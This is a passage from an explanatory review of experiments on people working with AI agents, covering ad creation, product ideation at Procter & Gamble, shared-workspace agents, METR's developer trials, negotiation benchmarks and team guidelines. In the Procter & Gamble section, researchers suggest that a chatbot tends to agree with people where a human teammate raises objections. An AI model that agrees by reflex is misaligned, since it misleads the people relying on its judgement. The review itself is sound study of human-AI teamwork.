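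These studies can show whether an agent that has learned from a vast amount of human data still has trouble coordinating with people. They cannot settle whether self-play produces good partners for people, because a language model learns first by predicting human text, and none of the experiments below compared such a model with an agent trained by self-play. The amount of work a person finishes with an agent is a poor measure of coordination, since it may rise simply because the agent writes quickly, even if the two keep misunderstanding each other.

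### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many online ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. The participants came from Prolific and did not have to be marketing professionals. Partners could edit the same ad and chat beside it. Every ten seconds, the GPT-4o agent received the state of the workspace and chose whether to write, edit, pick or generate an image, or wait. It could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards what kind of partner they had.

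People working with an agent submitted 50% more ads per person than people in human pairs, but each human pair submitted more in total than a person with an agent. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), a related paper, reports 7,266 ads from the 1,258 people who worked with agents, or 5.8 each. The remaining ads come to about 3.9 per person in the human pairs, or about 7.7 per pair.

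Nobody in the experiment worked alone. If a person working alone would also have made about six ads, the agent did not increase output, and the 50% gap reflects the time two people spend coordinating. Ju and Aral acknowledge this limitation, though they interpret the result as a sign that an agent can partly replace a colleague.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Text from the human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs, and images scored 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Better text attracted slightly more clicks, but the human-AI teams' advantage in text corresponded to only about 1% more clicks. Their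 ads were also more alike than those from human pairs.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble who spent a day in mid-2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot that used GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Evaluators who did not know the conditions scored each proposal from 1 to 10.

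| Condition | Average quality compared with a person alone without AI, in standard deviations | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

The chatbot improved a lone person's proposal at least as much as a colleague did. Adding a colleague to a person who already had the chatbot raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. Pairs with AI did not score significantly higher than pairs without it (p = .24). Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their lead was not significant over pairs without AI (p = .19) and was of borderline significance over individuals with AI (p = .06). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot helps one professional write a better proposal, but much weaker evidence that having both a chatbot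 and a colleague is better than having just one of them.

Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long as those written without it. The evaluators may have given some credit for detail that a chatbot can produce easily, although more detail can also make a proposal better.

The chatbot replaced part of what a colleague from another department normally contributes. Researchers working alone without it tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff market-oriented ones. This difference largely disappeared when they used the chatbot.

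The chatbot was less useful for choosing among ideas. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas and then developed one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs who used AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that this is because a human teammate raises objections while a chatbot tends to agree, or because people understand ideas less well when they did not come up with them. The chatbot's ideas were better on average, so the final proposals made with AI were still better.

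### Real users in a shared workspace

The Procter & Gamble chatbot answered questions but did not work on the proposal itself. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a web application in which a person and an agent can both edit a document, run searches or send messages at any time. Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need used it in 150 sessions, 50 on each of three tasks: planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The agent used GPT-4o. For comparison, a fully autonomous agent did the same tasks from the person's initial request.

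Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions. These margins are large, but the autonomous agent had no access to the wishes users expressed in conversation, and people may favour a result they helped to shape. The study also had no comparison with people working alone.

Many of these successful sessions involved poor coordination. In the records, the researchers found communication failures in 65% of sessions, such as an agent working for a long time without saying what it was doing. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by treating each new message as a separate task.

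All 150 sessions with people still ended with a finished product, which Shao and colleagues attribute to users making sure that the work got done. Simulated users, who were limited to 30 steps, did this less reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered 99% of the travel plans when it worked alone, but only 68% when it collaborated with a simulated user.

### Experienced developers and their own code

Professionals can also misjudge how much an agent helps them. The 2025 trial in which open-source developers complained that AI lacked their background knowledge also timed their work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach notes in *93% of developers use AI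 coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

METR, which ran the first trial, started a second in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

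METR believes that the true speed-up was larger, because the trial increasingly missed the work where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) is more confident and describes the data as suggesting a material speed-up.

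The trial does not show why the earlier slowdown became a likely speed-up. The newer tools may understand developers better, or they may just write better code. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something unrelated while an agent worked, which made their hours hard to count. A developer who hands over a task and returns an hour later needs less moment-to-moment coordination than an Overcooked player, but a misunderstanding at the start can waste the whole hour.

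### Comparisons with the better partner alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in 2024 of 106 experiments with 370 results. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), it found that people working with AI did better on average than people without it, but significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. In one case, the AI was right 73% of the time alone, but a person and the AI together were right 69% of the time, because people were poor at judging when to trust it. Results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations tended to outperform the stronger partner when that partner was the person and to do worse when it was the AI.

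Most of those experiments predate agents that can edit a shared document or run code. None of the newer studies allows the same comparison, because each lacks at least one of the necessary conditions.

| Study of people working with AI | Compared with a person alone | Compared with AI alone | Compared with two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral | No | No | Yes |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
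| Shao and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| METR | Yes | No | No |

None of the four studies can therefore show that a person and an AI did better together than either would have done alone. Testing the AI alone would have been especially useful at Procter & Gamble, where many participants kept more than 75% of the chatbot's sentences in their final proposals. The chatbot might have scored nearly as well without the participants, or it might have needed their knowledge of the business to write anything useful.

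A later laboratory study, published in 2025 and cited by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, found that team performance fell even though the AI was better than people at the task. The decline reflected lower trust and coordination failures.

If the older pattern still holds, human partners will become a disadvantage on more tasks as agents improve, except where the person knows something the agent does not. The result then depends on whether the agent finds out what the person knows.

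### Asking at the right time and deferring to experts

Shao and colleagues tried to make agents ask more sensibly by having one version of their agent choose explicitly, before each step, whether to work on the task, send a message or do nothing. In tests with simulated users, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.59 to 0.66 in writing and from 0.31 to 0.43 in data analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered 94% of its travel plans, up from 68%, but GPT-4-turbo's writing score fell slightly.

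The same study measured how evenly the partners shared the initiative. If p₁ and p₂ are their shares of the messages that move the work forward, the balance is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

H is 1 when both partners send equal numbers of such messages and 0 when one partner sends them all. With real users, H was 0.88 for travel planning (a split of about 70 to 30) and 0.63 for writing (about 84 to 16). An even split is not always best, since an expert may have good reason to lead.

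The writing task shows how an agent can fall short with an expert. Users often knew the research area and had firm views on how to organise the papers, so they had to direct the agent step by step. They rated their satisfaction at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in data analysis, where the agent wrote and ran the code while people mostly thought of new questions. People also did more of the hands-on work in the writing task, taking 32% of their actions directly in the document or the search tools.

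Individual sessions show more clearly what useful deference looks like. In one, an agent noticed that a topic was only loosely related to the paper and asked the user to narrow the search. In another, an agent asked before installing a software package. A less successful agent kept hitting the same coding error without asking for help or using the suggestions the person had already made. These are selected examples, and the study did not compare an agent that defers to experts with an otherwise identical one that does not.

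The researchers tested whether an agent should wait for its turn. They hired professional travel planners and data analysts to use two versions of the system, one that made the person and the agent alternate and one that let both act at any time. In each profession, 14 of 20 preferred the version without turns. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 among the travel planners and from 3.55 to 4.25 among the analysts, but the quality of the work hardly changed. Participants' comments included praise for being able to step in at any time and a request that the agent ask for help when it hits an error.

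### Common ground and the division of work

Partners can divide work sensibly only if they agree on what is happening. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the term "shared situation awareness" for a common understanding of what every team member needs to know. For example, two people editing an ad both need to know which headline is final, but only one has to remember where the image came from.

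Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, created a game in which players change the colours of boxes to match a pattern. Some of the coloured materials require an axe and others a pickaxe, and each player starts with only one of these tools, so nobody can finish alone. Language-model agents asked for clarification, took their partner's point of view into account and planned around what the partner was doing. People described the collaboration as positive but wanted faster responses.

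The evidence that the agents understood their partners is indirect. It comes from behaviours that another language model identified in the records, and that model's agreement with human annotators ranged from fair to substantial. An agent can also ask a sensible question and then ignore the answer, as some did in Collaborative Gym.

Ju and Aral found that people sent 56% more messages to AI agents than to other people, and that a larger share of those messages concerned the task rather than feelings or small talk. Afterwards, 94.5% of those paired with an agent correctly identified it as one. Human-AI teams whose messages focused more on the task made ads that were rated higher, while human pairs whose conversation was friendlier made more ads.

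Ju and Aral sometimes describe these as effects of communication style, but they did not assign anyone a style. People who cared more about the job may have both written more instructions and made better ads. The link with the number of ads was also slight. The estimates imply that a person who wrote to the agent only about the task would have submitted half an ad more than a person who never wrote about the task.

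People making ads with an agent left 58% of the writing to it, compared with 50% for the average member of a human pair. After a person praised something the agent had written, the agent's share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise between people had no such effect. People seem to have tried the agent out, found that it wrote well and then given it more to write. Those who handed over more text got better text but not better images, which is consistent with the agent being good at writing but not at images. They also made fewer ads, and their ads were more alike.

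### Several people and agents on one job

An agent working with two people instead of one also has to figure out who knows what and whose instructions take priority. The most substantial evidence here from professionals comes from the 126 pairs who worked with AI at Procter & Gamble. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, perhaps because one member dominated. More of the proposals from pairs with AI fell in between.

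Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot helped both members contribute. But people who worked alone with the chatbot also wrote more balanced proposals, and they had no colleague who could dominate them. So the chatbot may have made everyone's proposals more balanced without changing how the two people in a team worked together. Transcripts of who suggested what would help to separate these explanations.

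In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) studied 1,482 simulated sessions of data analysis. Adding members to a team with no structure could lower its performance. Khatua and colleagues similarly found that two coding agents did worse than one. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé then gave each team a shared memory and required a designated member to approve certain actions. Performance improved, most clearly in teams with three simulated people, and the members' expertise had more influence on what the team did.

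An approval step is a direct way to make an agent defer, so this is one of the few experiments on that skill. Its main weakness is that language models played the people. The simulated expert reads every request, but a busy human expert might approve requests without reading them or leave the team waiting for hours. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for live experiments with any number of people and agents, which researchers could use to repeat the comparison with real teams.

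### Agents that schedule and bargain for a user

An agent that handles someone's email or calendar also has to coordinate with people outside the team, whose interests may conflict with the user's. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests two such jobs, scheduling a meeting and buying a product, though not email itself. In the scheduling task, the agent knows how much its user values each free slot, and the other side has the opposite preferences. In the buying task, each side has a private limit on the price. For a purchase, the agent's score is

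(highest price the user would pay − price agreed) / (highest price the user would pay − lowest price the seller would accept)

If the user would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a deal at $80 scores 0.5 and a deal at $98 scores 0.05. A separate diligence score compares the agent's steps with those of a simple, competent negotiator, so an agent gets less credit for accepting a lucky first offer.

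The four models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost always booked the meeting or agreed on a purchase. But their scores in the purchases were close to zero, meaning that nearly all the available benefit went to the seller. Their scheduling scores were better but below the midpoint on average. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price in 95% of purchases. The other three usually negotiated with reasonable care but still got a poor price. Instructions to push for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchases, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

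These results clearly show that an agent can complete a task without serving its user well. They are weaker evidence about coordination between the agent and its user, because no person took part and the agent received the user's preferences as numbers. A real assistant would have to infer them or ask. Microsoft Research also notes that hard bargaining is sometimes a mistake, for instance with a senior executive whose goodwill matters more than the time of one meeting. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses similar scores as rewards to train small models, which could teach them to bargain harder without teaching them when to hold back.

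In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling employees' own belongings for them in its San Francisco office. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents represented 69 people and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Sellers with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item than sellers with Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable because the average deal was about $22. The people with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an agent negotiates when the user isn't watching.

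### Guidelines for human-agent teams

Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, drew up 24 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, then revised them with ten more experts. Some are for the agent itself, and designers can put them in its instructions. Others are for the person working with the agent, the team's designer, or the organisation, which should train its staff and audit the teams periodically.

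Several of these aims match the skills discussed above. An agent should tell its teammates what it can and cannot do, keep its progress visible, share the initiative on interdependent tasks, and be proactive in ways that suit how the team works. These aims can conflict. An agent that reports everything is easy to follow but tiring to work with, and one workshop participant warned that people don't want "an explanation for every click".

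The ten experts thought the guidelines could help prevent problems in workplace teams. Yurrita and colleagues tested whether the guidelines were relevant, clear and useful for generating ideas. This is a reasonable first step, but expert approval does not show that a team will work better by following them. One guideline is that agents should communicate in a straightforward, action-oriented way. Ju and Aral found that task-focused messages correlated with better ads, which gives this guideline some support, but people wrote those messages, and nobody has yet shown that an agent improves a team's work by writing in the same style.
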